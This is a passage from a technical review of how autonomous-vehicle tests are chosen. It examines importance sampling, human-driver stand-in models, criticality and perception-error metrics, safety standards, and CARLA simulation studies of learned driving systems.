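Giving benign scenarios 1,000 of the 100,000 tests makes the estimate unbiased but hardly improves it. The chance that all 1,000 pass is (1 − 0.00002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 98%, and the tester then reports about 10 per million again. In the other 2%, a benign failure turns up. Its weight is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, so it adds 990 per million to the estimate, and the tester reports a rate about 34 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but no single programme produces an estimate close to it.

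The usual error bars also exclude the true rate. With 99 critical failures and no benign ones, the standard calculation gives a narrow 95% interval of about 8 to 12 per million. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning about miles driven without a fatal crash gives a sounder bound. A thousand benign passes show with 95% confidence only that the benign failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 150 times the actual rate. The tester would need about 150,000 benign tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one benign failure.

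The variance is lowest when each group's share of the tests is proportional to its frequency times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. That gives benign scenarios 93% of the tests, which is more than their share of the failures, because each benign failure takes so many tests to find. The typical error falls from nearly five times the true rate to about half of it. But sampling scenarios as they occur on the road, with 99% benign, would give an error of about 58%, so importance sampling reduces the error very little here.

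The error from ignoring benign scenarios depends on how often the system fails in them. If that failure rate were 1 in 10 million, benign scenarios would account for only 1% of all failures, and the error would be very small.

### Stand-in drivers

To choose q well, a tester needs to know roughly where the system fails, which is what the tests are meant to find out. The method in the 2019 paper uses its stand-in model in place of that knowledge. Feng and colleagues prove that the variance would be zero if the tested vehicle's crash probability were the same multiple of the stand-in's in every scenario. Any variance therefore comes from differences in that multiple between scenarios.

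They based the stand-in on human driving data because little data from automated vehicles was public. They argue that scenarios critical for human drivers are also meaningful tests for automated vehicles, and that many driving systems learn by imitating people. Their formula sets the share of tests run outside the library equal to the share of the stand-in's crashes that happen there. If the stand-in never crashes in benign scenarios, that share is zero, even if the actual system does crash in them.

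The 2023 *Nature* study extended the method from short scenarios to continuous traffic. Feng and colleagues used recorded driving to build a simulation in which each surrounding vehicle picks a manoeuvre ten times a second with realistic probabilities. At each moment, a criticality measure checks whether a crash could follow within about a second. If it could, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a close cut-in. Otherwise, the traffic behaves naturally. The weight for a run is the product of the ratios P/q over all its steps.

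They trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. Crashes were so rare that almost all the training data carried no useful signal, so they deleted the uncritical moments and joined up the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of time steps. On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary traffic produced 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs of 400 metres, while the trained traffic produced 32,100. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 runs with the trained traffic and 190 million with ordinary traffic.

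The researchers then drove a real car running the open-source software Autoware among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. They reached their target precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with more than 20 million tests per track in ordinary traffic.

The deletion affects the network's training, but the tests still contain uncritical moments at their natural frequency, so if the car swerved into its neighbour for no reason, the crash would count. Such a crash is unlikely to occur in only 156 tests, though. Their figures imply a crash rate on the highway track of about 1.2 per million tests in ordinary traffic. Suppose failures like this caused a crash in one test in 10,000. That would be about 80 times the estimated rate, yet there would be a more than 98% chance of no such crash in 156 tests.

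Feng and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. When their network learned only from traffic it had generated, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Training rewarded low measured variance, which a network can achieve by never producing a certain kind of crash. They solved this by gathering the training data with a fixed rule that made a hostile move 1% of the time and otherwise followed natural behaviour. They varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving weather and temporary changes such as roadworks to later research, so their estimates do not cover failures that depend on those conditions.

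Other work tries to reduce the mismatch between the stand-in vehicle and the tested one. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) proposes a library that adapts during testing. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines adaptive testing with dense reinforcement learning, but its training still starts from critical states and removes uncritical ones. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that such methods often use simplified models of chance events, which can make the simulation less realistic.

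Searching with the driving system itself is a more promising way to find benign failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two such search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system, where they found failures that plain random simulation did not. In earlier research, one of these methods, Adaptive Stress Testing, caused collisions by adding noise to the vehicle's perception. Such a search can find failures that a stand-in with perfect perception would never have.

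In their 2026 test in continuous traffic, Liu and colleagues still use a human-driver model as the stand-in. They mainly add surrounding drivers who sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, with error rates tuned to reproduce the mix of crash types in real statistics. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports results for Autoware.Universe, a later version of the software. Autoware.Universe showed 6 of 14 basic competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. At that crash rate, random simulated driving would have found crashes quickly too. Importance sampling helps most with systems that seldom crash, and those systems need the most tests to rule out benign failures.

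### When benign failures do little harm

The invented example has so far counted every failure equally, whether it scrapes a bumper or kills someone. If a failure in a benign scenario instead does a hundredth of the harm of one in a critical scenario, benign scenarios still hold two thirds of the failures, but critical scenarios account for 98% of the expected harm. Running only critical scenarios would therefore understate the harm by 2%. The plan with the least variance would give benign scenarios 12% of the tests instead of 93%, and its typical error would be about 11% of the true harm. The plan that gave them 1% would have a typical error of about 17%, compared with a nearly fivefold error when every failure counted the same. A developer who cares about injuries can reasonably put most of the effort into critical scenarios.

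Two further points support this defence. First, a long TTC gives the system time to recover. If it misses an object at seven seconds, it may still detect it at five and brake comfortably. Second, a test fleet meets benign scenarios all day on public roads. If a scenario lasts ten seconds, 150,000 benign ones take a little over 400 hours of driving. Track and simulator tests can then concentrate on scenarios that are rare on the road. Neither point is conclusive, because a system may misread an unfamiliar object until impact, and new software may fail in situations that earlier versions handled.

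The hundredfold difference in harm is the crucial assumption. It is plausible if benign failures happen at low speed. By the fatality model that Westhofen and colleagues quote, a collision that changes a vehicle's speed by 3.6 m/s is about 60 times less likely to kill than one that changes it by 10 m/s. But a low score when the tester selects the scenario does not guarantee a low speed at impact. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a lorry standing across the road 300 metres ahead, TTC is 10 seconds and the required deceleration is 1.5 m/s², so the scenario is benign. If the system never detects the lorry, the car hits it at 30 m/s, and the chance of a death is about 80% by the same model.

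A few failures of this kind can change the result. Suppose critical failures in the example are 10 m/s collisions, and benign failures are mostly 3.6 m/s collisions. If about one in 160 benign failures were a 30 m/s collision, benign scenarios would account for as many expected deaths as critical ones. Without any 30 m/s collisions, benign scenarios would account for only about 3% of expected deaths. The defence therefore depends on the mix of benign failures, which a tester who finds only a handful of them cannot measure. It also depends on slow collisions being mild whoever is hit, but a slow vehicle can seriously injure a pedestrian, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023.

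Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, include speed in a mathematical model of when failures matter. A simulated vehicle moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is above or below 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often vehicles move between these states. When a hazard appears, the system may detect it on time, detect it late or overlook it.

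Missed detections contributed most to serious accidents during fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving at intersections. With a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking any hazard, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers improve perception first for fast driving between intersections.

This supports the view that speed matters, but it cannot show that benign failures are harmless, because the model assumes they are. In the model, an accident can happen only in a state that requires braking, which rules out accidents caused by a needless swerve on a clear road. The researchers counted a vehicle as braking for a hazard only if it slowed by at least 2 m/s², so a driver who brakes gently and early for a distant lorry never enters such a state. The model also treats any accident below 15 m/s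 (54 km/h) as minor. That threshold is high even for collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, the only kind the model considers. By the fatality model above, a collision that changes a vehicle's speed by 50 km/h, just under the limit, is fatal about once in 27 cases.

### How regulations and standards choose scenarios

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, starts from three traffic situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. It then uses a model of a careful human driver to separate the collisions that the system must prevent from those that nobody could be expected to prevent. This sets an upper limit on test difficulty, much like the infeasible level in Liu and colleagues' test.

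Under ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, testers likewise consider which hazards are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The standard groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, the movements of other traffic or control of the vehicle. The perception group gives testers a reason to include a scenario with a long TTC, if they recognise what makes it hard to perceive.

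ISO 21448 starts from the system instead of the traffic. It covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the design or a learned component is inadequate for the situation. Analysts look for these weaknesses and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, if a detector's training data contained few overturned lorries, an overturned lorry is a possible triggering condition and belongs in the tests whether it is 20 metres ahead or 200. The analysts assess severity afterwards, by considering what harm the resulting behaviour could cause.

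Liu and colleagues consider this approach essential but insufficient, because it examines the vehicle's own functions more than its effect on surrounding traffic. It also covers only hazards that someone has thought of, such as the overturned lorry. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified, and they must again decide how many tests in that search to devote to driving that looks safe.

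## Tests of the metrics on recorded traffic

Choosing tests by criticality score assumes that a worse score means a higher chance of a crash. Researchers have checked this assumption mainly on human drivers, using naturalistic driving studies, in which instrumented cars record everyday trips. The 100-Car study covered about 2 million miles in a year, and a later American study, SHRP2, was much larger.

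### Near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes

An analysis of the 100-Car data, *Evaluating relationship between near crashes and crashes*, found a strong relationship between how often factors contributed to crashes and to near-crashes. It also found that pooling them consistently underestimates risk. A Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, calls near-crashes a practical and validated alternative for studying crash risk, specifically for events of high and moderate severity.

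Near-crashes do carry information about crashes, but how much depends on the manoeuvre. In the SHRP2 data, Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, found about 16 near-crashes per severe crash when a vehicle turned across another's path and 115 when a car ran into the one ahead. Hauer's crash-to-conflict ratio therefore differs sevenfold between these two common manoeuvres.

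Suppose a fleet has 115 rear-end near-crashes and 16 turning ones, which corresponds to one severe crash of each type. A system that halves rear-end events cuts near-crashes by 44% and severe crashes by 25%. A system that halves turning events cuts near-crashes by only 6%, but severe crashes also by 25%. Someone who only counted near-crashes would strongly prefer the first system, although both prevent the same number of severe crashes. Bärgman and colleagues correct for this by weighting each scenario type by its own ratio. They warn that the correction assumes a system reduces near-crashes and severe crashes at the same rate. An automated system might avoid fewer near-crashes and still create more severe crashes, or the reverse, and no ratio measured on human drivers would reveal this.

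Researchers also have not agreed which TTC value marks danger. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue that values from about 1.0 to 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The correlation between near-miss counts and crash counts varies with the context, the threshold and the study design. They conclude that such measures can rank situations by severity but cannot give the absolute risk.

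Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate absolute risk without waiting for crashes. The analyst takes all encounters in which TTC fell below a threshold, fits a curve to how far below it they fell, and extends the curve to zero, where a crash happens. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution,

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where Y is the number of seconds below the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) credits this method with making the choice of threshold less subjective. Li and colleagues object that it relies on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify.

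A calculation shows why they object. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a σ of 0.3, 35% of the encounters below the threshold also fall below 1.2 seconds if ξ is −0.1, and 39% do if ξ is 0.1. An analyst would need a lot of data to tell these two curves apart, but the first predicts a crash in about 1 of every 1,000 encounters below the threshold and the second in about 1 of every 58. With a ξ of −0.2, the curve falls to zero at the point of contact, so the predicted probability of a crash is zero.

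This criticism has limited relevance to choosing tests. Selection needs only a correct ranking, and importance weights depend on how often a scenario occurs, so neither requires the metric to give an absolute crash risk. Whether the ranking is correct matters more.

### Warnings before real crashes

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, tested the ranking on recorded crashes. They replayed sequences from the 100-Car study and issued a warning whenever a score passed a threshold. They measured the result by recall, the share of dangerous sequences that triggered a warning, and precision, the share of warnings that were justified.

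The test used 180 sequences that led to a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones. With thresholds that gave at least 80% recall, three motion-based measures, including a two-dimensional TTC, reached a precision of about 99%. At 90% recall, the precision of the two-dimensional TTC fell to 65%, while the other two stayed above 97%. A rule that always gave a warning would have had a precision of 58%, because that was the share of dangerous sequences.

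The high figures somewhat overstate how well the metrics work. The researchers left out safe sequences with any deceleration above 1.5 m/s², which removed many of the cases hardest to tell apart. Dangerous sequences are also far rarer on the road than in this sample, so precision would be much lower on the road.

The motion-based measures did worse on crashes from SHRP2. The two-dimensional TTC had a precision of zero at 80% recall, which suggests that no threshold would have caught 80% of the crashes. The other two measures had precisions of 87% and 93% at 80% recall, and 76% and 70% at 90% recall. A small neural network, trained on comparisons between moments in the 100-Car data, had a precision of 96% at 80% recall and 94% at 90% recall. During training it learned, for example, to score a moment just before a crash above an earlier moment in the same sequence.

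The network measures danger to a human driver better than the standard formulas do, using only the sizes, speeds, headings and spacing of the two vehicles. The formulas therefore miss useful information about human crashes, even in the data they already have. But the network has no input for whether a detector would recognise the other vehicle, so it could still give a low score to a situation that a learned system gets wrong.

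### A classifier trained on criticality labels

The established metrics appear at first to do much worse in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, September 2026), which compared six of them with machine-learning classifiers. Vulnerable road users are people without a vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers found that real accident datasets lacked details such as speeds and vehicle dimensions, so they used DeepAccident, a simulated dataset based on American crash reports. From 480 scenarios, each seen from four vehicles, they obtained 161,744 frames containing about 5.5 million labelled objects. The task was to decide whether each object was critical, meaning that the ego vehicle had to perceive it to stay out of danger.

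They scored each method by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. RSS had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.24, so its F1 was 0.35, compared with a simple average of 0.47.

| Method, all types of road user | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| TTC allowing for acceleration | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
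| Time-to-accident | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Speed squared divided by TTC | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| SACRED, a set of distance rules for motorways | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| RSS | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gradient boosting (two versions) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 and 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

TTC and time-to-accident both have an F1 of about 0.14, but for opposite reasons. TTC missed 92% of the critical objects, and 97% of the critical pedestrians, but nearly all the objects it flagged were critical. Time-to-accident flagged nearly everything, so its precision of 0.08 is roughly the share of objects that were critical. Flagging every object would therefore also give an F1 of about 0.14, and only RSS scores clearly higher.

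How much this counts against the metrics depends on how the labels were made. Gamerdinger and colleagues describe two automatic rules, and no human judged the scenes. Under the first, an object is critical if TTC, RSS and the index that divides speed squared by TTC all flag it. Under the second, an object is critical if it could reach the ego vehicle's path within the time considered. For the second rule, they assume that pedestrians may walk in any direction and vehicles may steer within set limits.

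If the first rule had produced all the scored labels, TTC would have flagged every critical object and its recall would be 1, not 0.08. The second rule must therefore have produced most of them, and it defines criticality differently from TTC. It may count a pedestrian walking along the pavement as critical because they could step into the road, while TTC is infinite because their present motion leads to no contact. The low recall of TTC mostly reflects this difference in definition and does not show that TTC overlooked 92% of the objects that went on to cause harm.

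The same reasoning applies to the classifiers' high scores, because the classifiers learned to reproduce a rule based on position, size, direction and speed, which were among their inputs. Four methods that grouped the objects without labels scored only 0.09 to 0.17, which suggests that the classifiers scored higher because they had learned the rule. Their scores may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers set each classifier's decision threshold on the test data.

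They also propose a new metric for pedestrians, which achieved an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.39 for RSS. It assumes a fast walking speed of 2.8 m/s and checks whether the area the pedestrian could reach overlaps with the area the vehicle could reach. It also has a minimum zone of 6 metres, so a pedestrian close to a stationary car still counts. The metric is a sensible correction to formulas that treat people like slow cars. However, it calculates the vehicle's reachable area the same way as one of the labelling rules, which may explain part of the improvement.

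A classifier trained on such labels cannot learn, for example, that a detector often misses overturned lorries, because no label depended on a detector. Labels from human judges would not solve this either, since people would probably mark the scenes that look dangerous to a driver who sees everything in them.

### Metrics built around perception errors

Other researchers start from the perception software's errors. They compare its output with ground truth and assess the consequences of each error, which can be a phantom (a detected object that isn't there) or a miss (a real object the software failed to detect). *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) weights objects by distance, TTC, and whether they are on a collision course, so that missing an important object counts more against the detector.

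Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the cost in physical units. Their False Speed Reduction (FSR) measures how much a phantom would slow the car. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at v₁ and the phantom appears to be moving at v₂, a distance d ahead. During a reaction time t_r, which they set to 0.3 seconds, the gap shrinks by (v₁ − v₂)t_r. The usual formula for required deceleration then applies to the remaining gap:

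b = (v₁ − v₂)² / 2[d − (v₁ − v₂)t_r].

FSR is the average of b multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. In one recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds while the car moved at about 8 m/s. TTC ranged from 3 to 7 seconds and the required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², so no single moment looked alarming. But FSR was 7.2 m/s, almost as high as the car's speed.

FSR is better read as an index than as a forecast, because its highest value in the study was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. The recorded driver never braked for the phantom, so the calculation requires the same braking again in every frame. A real car would need less braking after it slowed down.

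For missed objects, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking needed at any moment while the software is missing the object. Let a₂ be the acceleration of the missed vehicle, which is negative if it is braking. After the reaction time, the closing speed u and the gap g are

u = v₁ − v₂ − a₂t_r and g = d − (v₁ − v₂)t_r + ½a₂t_r².

If the ego vehicle then brakes at b, the closing speed falls at a rate of b + a₂. The vehicles just avoid contact if u² / 2(b + a₂) = g, which gives

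b = u² / 2g − a₂.

MDR is the highest value of b during the miss, capped at 10 m/s². Kaul and colleagues call an MDR below 2 m/s² safe and one of 4 m/s² or more critical.

Drivers can also steer, so a third measure, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), gives the sideways acceleration needed to get past. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, with a safety margin of 0.5 metres, need their centres to be w = 2.3 metres apart. If y is the sideways offset they would have without steering, and T is the time left after the reaction, then

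LEA = 2(w − |y|) / T²,

or zero if they would already clear each other. With an offset of 0.7 metres and 2 seconds left, LEA is a gentle 0.8 m/s². With 1 second left, it is 3.2 m/s². The formula doesn't check whether the next lane is free.

The researchers applied these measures to three perception systems on the validation sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets of labelled driving recordings. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds, which supports the view that most perception errors do little harm. Error counts can also mislead. On nuScenes, one system produced more phantom cars than another (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms accounted for a third less unnecessary braking in total.

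The most relevant result for scenario selection is that TTC stayed above 4 seconds for 32% of the 3,237 missed objects with an MDR above 3 m/s². A tester filtering by TTC would have discarded that 32%. On its face, this is consistent with TTC hiding serious perception failures.

The number of critical misses found with MDR is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on which objects are filtered out first. MDR considers only motion along the road, so Kaul and colleagues first select objects that could possibly collide with the ego vehicle. Their filter assumes that each vehicle could drift up to 25 metres to either side within five seconds, and 98% of the missed objects passed it. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were not in the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres. A stricter filter, which predicts a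 single path for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47. It also raised the rank correlation between MDR and ordinary required deceleration from 0.30 to 0.68.

The formula can also overstate the braking required. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres behind a car at 9 m/s that is braking at 4 m/s². TTC is 30 seconds, but b comes to 4.1 m/s², which is critical. The published equations keep applying the front car's deceleration after it has stopped, so it effectively reverses towards the ego vehicle. Allowing it to stop reduces the required braking to about 1.3 m/s². Kaul and colleagues present the scores as a way to find candidates for closer inspection, and say that no single score establishes that an event is dangerous. The 32% are therefore cases to check, and nobody has yet reported how many of them are real hazards.

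### Adding severity to perception scores

Two related metrics from the University of Tübingen also account for the likely harm from a collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first published at a conference in 2020) uses RSS distances to decide which missed objects matter, then reduces the score according to how badly a collision could hurt someone. In one recorded scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported none that weren't there, for a precision of 100%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist, so the safety score was zero. The researchers had increased the speeds in the recording to create a collision course, so this score does not show that the detector was dangerous in the original traffic.

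On a selection of longer recordings from KITTI, another public dataset, two detectors both found 73% of the objects but had safety scores of 0.69 and 0.46. The second detector also reported many more phantom objects, so missed critical objects may explain only part of the gap in scores.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the newer metric, which multiplies an object's criticality by the expected severity of a collision and adds a score for lane detection. Criticality depends partly on TTC, which contributes almost its full weight at 1 second and almost nothing at 4 seconds, and partly on how close the object is predicted to pass. As published, the distance part gives nearly full criticality to anything predicted to pass within 3.5 metres, however far in the future. The metric would therefore count a missed truck 100 metres ahead, which is an improvement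 on TTC, but it would also count many ordinary cars in the oncoming lane. *EPSM* tested the metric on simulated scenarios with artificially generated detection errors, so its performance on the mistakes of real detectors has yet to be measured.

These metrics fully correct only one of the six ways in which a dangerous scenario can get a low score, the missing object, which ground truth puts back into the calculation. They help with static or thin objects only if someone has labelled them, and Kaul and colleagues reported results only for cars and trucks, not for poles or chains. FSR captures one danger that a system creates itself, braking for an object that isn't there, but it would not detect a needless swerve around a mailbox that the system had correctly perceived. EPSM's lane score could catch an error that takes a car into oncoming traffic, but not a flooded underpass in the correct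 lane. None of the metrics covers what happens after the first contact.

Even a metric that includes the type of road user can still underrate some low-speed collisions. By EPSM's injury model, a car that hits a 40-year-old pedestrian at 13 km/h has about a 16% chance of killing or seriously injuring them, and about a 32% chance if the pedestrian is 70. EPSM treats any chance below 50% as no predicted harm to the pedestrian and gives it a low severity score. The designers chose that cut-off, and a lower one would be easy to justify.

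All these metrics also need ground truth, which limits their use for selecting tests. Kaul and colleagues note that theirs cannot run in a moving car. A developer can apply them to a labelled dataset, but most of a fleet's recordings have no labels. Labelling only the recordings with a low TTC would mean filtering by TTC again.

### The driver behind the recording

Even with perfect labels, the human driver controls the car in a recording, so the software's mistakes don't affect how it moves. In the earlier example of the truck standing across the road, the human driver brakes evenly and stops in time. Suppose perception software processes that recording and misses the truck in every frame. The required braking never exceeds its starting value of about 1 m/s² because the human is already slowing down. MDR is therefore about 1 m/s², which counts as safe. If the same software had been in control,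 with no other system to intervene, the car would have hit the truck at 50 km/h.

The recording also contains only the situations that its driver got into. If the driver always left a long gap, the recording has no examples of how the software would handle a short one. If an automated system stops in the middle of a junction for no reason, the danger depends on how the drivers behind it react, and a recording of someone who drove straight through contains none of those reactions.

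*PRISMA* (2023) partly addresses this. It derives risk measures from recorded traffic by simulating many variations of each situation. The measures adapt to the recorded data, but the analyst can also add a model of an automated driving system to estimate the risk with that system in control. The estimate then depends on how well the model reproduces the system's mistakes. If the model always perceives the truck, it would brake for it, and the estimated risk would be low, just as it is for the recording of the human driver.

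## Simulation experiments with learned driving systems

Closed-loop simulation avoids this problem with recordings, because the system under test does the driving. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used it to study how learned systems fail. Most ran in CARLA, and most searched for dangerous situations, so they provide more evidence about those than about calm ones.

### Searching around near misses

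*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that starts from simulated drives in which nothing went wrong. It looks for moments when the car came close to a collision and tries variations of them.

Foresee begins with the road users that came near the ego vehicle, within 10 metres for vehicles and 50 metres for pedestrians. If their path crossed the ego vehicle's path, the moment counts as risky. If not, Foresee slightly alters the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn and checks whether any of the altered paths passes within 2 metres of the other road user. It then ranks the risky moments and cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the top ones. It runs each clip four times with the nearest road user either changed to a different model of vehicle or given a random steering angle.

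Naziri and Stocco tested two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, which combine camera and lidar data. Their main tests used 120 routes on one CARLA map, with situations such as a vehicle running a red light or an obstacle just after a turn. For each system, they dropped the routes it failed without any changes, 17 for InterFuser and 9 for Transfuser. The comparison took 34,416 simulations and produced more than 609 failures.

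The researchers compared Foresee with random choice and with SelfOracle, a learned failure predictor. SelfOracle trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct camera images from normal driving. It treats a bad reconstruction as a warning, because it means the image is unlike those the network trained on. Foresee responds to motion instead. The table gives the average number of collisions for 10-second clips and up to four moments per route.

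| How the tester chose the moments | InterFuser | Transfuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee exposed 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. This is good evidence that predicted motion helps to find scenarios in which learned systems collide, although most of the gain came from tests of InterFuser. The set-up also favoured predicted motion over SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar images. The weather was clear, SelfOracle had trained on images from the same map, and only another road user's model or steering changed, so few images were unfamiliar. SelfOracle still found twice as many InterFuser collisions as random choice.

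Nearness alone led to fewer collisions per moment than the full method. When Naziri and Stocco took nearby road users in order of appearance, they found 30 InterFuser collisions from 335 moments, about as many as with random choice. The full method found 93 from 274. With Transfuser, nearness led to slightly more collisions than the full method (34 against 28) but needed twice as many moments.

They also ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser, with a clip around every second of every drive. With 10-second clips, it found 233 collisions, while Foresee found 94, or 40% as many. Because the clips overlap, the search may have counted the same hazard several times, so Foresee may have missed fewer hazards than these figures suggest. The exhaustive search also took ten times as long as Foresee. Starting with near misses is sensible when time is short, but testing only those will miss some collisions.

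### Collisions that followed a long TTC

Naziri and Stocco checked whether Foresee had only picked situations that were already obviously dangerous. They took the most critical encounters in each drive from the exhaustive search, described them by their lowest TTC, distance and relative speed, and trained a classifier to predict which ones led to a collision. Failures rarely came from one extreme value. Some failures had a TTC above 1,482 seconds and a distance above 150 metres when vehicles crossed in front of the ego vehicle, and some had a TTC above 30 seconds in right turns. The classifier's precision was only 0.12 to 0.41, so most of the encounters it flagged did not lead to a collision.

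The metric values come from the original drive, in which nobody crashed, so they don't prove that learned systems crash in kinematically benign scenarios. The collision happened in an altered copy, where the nearest vehicle may have had any steering angle the simulator accepts. If that vehicle swung towards the ego vehicle at the start of the clip, a metric applied to the altered scenario could have flagged it immediately. The finding still matters to a tester who filters recordings by TTC before creating variations, because the filter would discard some recordings whose variations lead to collisions.

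Two smaller experiments in the same study are more relevant to what the metrics miss. In one, Naziri and Stocco kept the traffic in the clips the same and changed only the weather, to heavy cloud, fog and rain. The two systems had 46 collisions in 776 tests, including 8 with pedestrians. TTC does not account for fog, so each clip would have had the same starting score in sunshine. But the clips were still near misses, and some of the collisions may be due to chance, since CARLA runs do not repeat exactly.

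The other experiment used Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system, which failed 30 times in 144 tests. In 21 of these failures, it hit a static object, such as a wall, a pole or a bench. Typically, a nearby vehicle edged into Apollo's lane and Apollo planned a sharp path to avoid it. Its control software then overcorrected from side to side until the car left the lane and hit something that its perception software did not reliably detect. A criticality metric might have flagged the nearby vehicle, but the collision was with a different object.

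A search can also target perception directly. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) varied scenarios for an earlier version of Apollo. In one set-up, the search favoured scenarios in which Apollo failed to detect more obstacles. The tests exposed weaknesses in perception, some of which led to collisions. Although the search considered more than motion, they then ranked the scenarios by danger and examined the top ones.

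### Failure boundaries

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) varied one quantity at a time to find where a system's behaviour changes. One of their seven families of CARLA scenarios requires the ego vehicle to pass between two parked cars. The gap shrinks in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers class any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked.

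They estimate two curves for each system. Commitment is the probability that it attempts a gap of width x, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. Where the results are mixed, they fit a logistic curve,

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))),

in which β sets the steepness and x* is the width at which the probability is one half. They call x* the failure boundary. If every failure lies on one side of every success, they report the two neighbouring widths between which the outcome changes. Each system drove each width three times, and resampling these runs gives an interval for the boundary. The repeats are necessary because CARLA can produce different outcomes from identical settings. In one check, the same scenario scored 53.7 in one run and 32.2 in another.

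Ideally, a driver attempts only the gaps it can pass, so the boundary for attempting a gap coincides with the boundary for passing it. For TFv6, a learned system, the two boundaries were 0.02 metres apart, at 2.82 and 2.84 metres. SimLingo, another learned system, attempted every gap, even the closed one, and passed cleanly only when the gap was at least 3.38 metres wide.

The usual CARLA driving score can hide this difference, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. For example, a system that correctly stops at a blockage after completing 40% of its route would score 40, while one that pushes through, finishes the route and keeps 55% of its score after penalties would score 55. In the experiment, SimLingo never stopped at a blocked gap and averaged 52.2 there, while the three systems that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6.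 Systems that pushed through did not always score higher, however. BridgeDrive also never stopped, and once pushed a parked car 55 metres, but it averaged only 36.1.

Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy:

DA = ½ · [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)].

A system that always stops gets 0.5. Across the three families in which stopping is sometimes right, a rule-based program with access to simulator data averaged 0.74, TFv6 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. Choosing scenarios carefully is of little use if the failure then raises the system's score.

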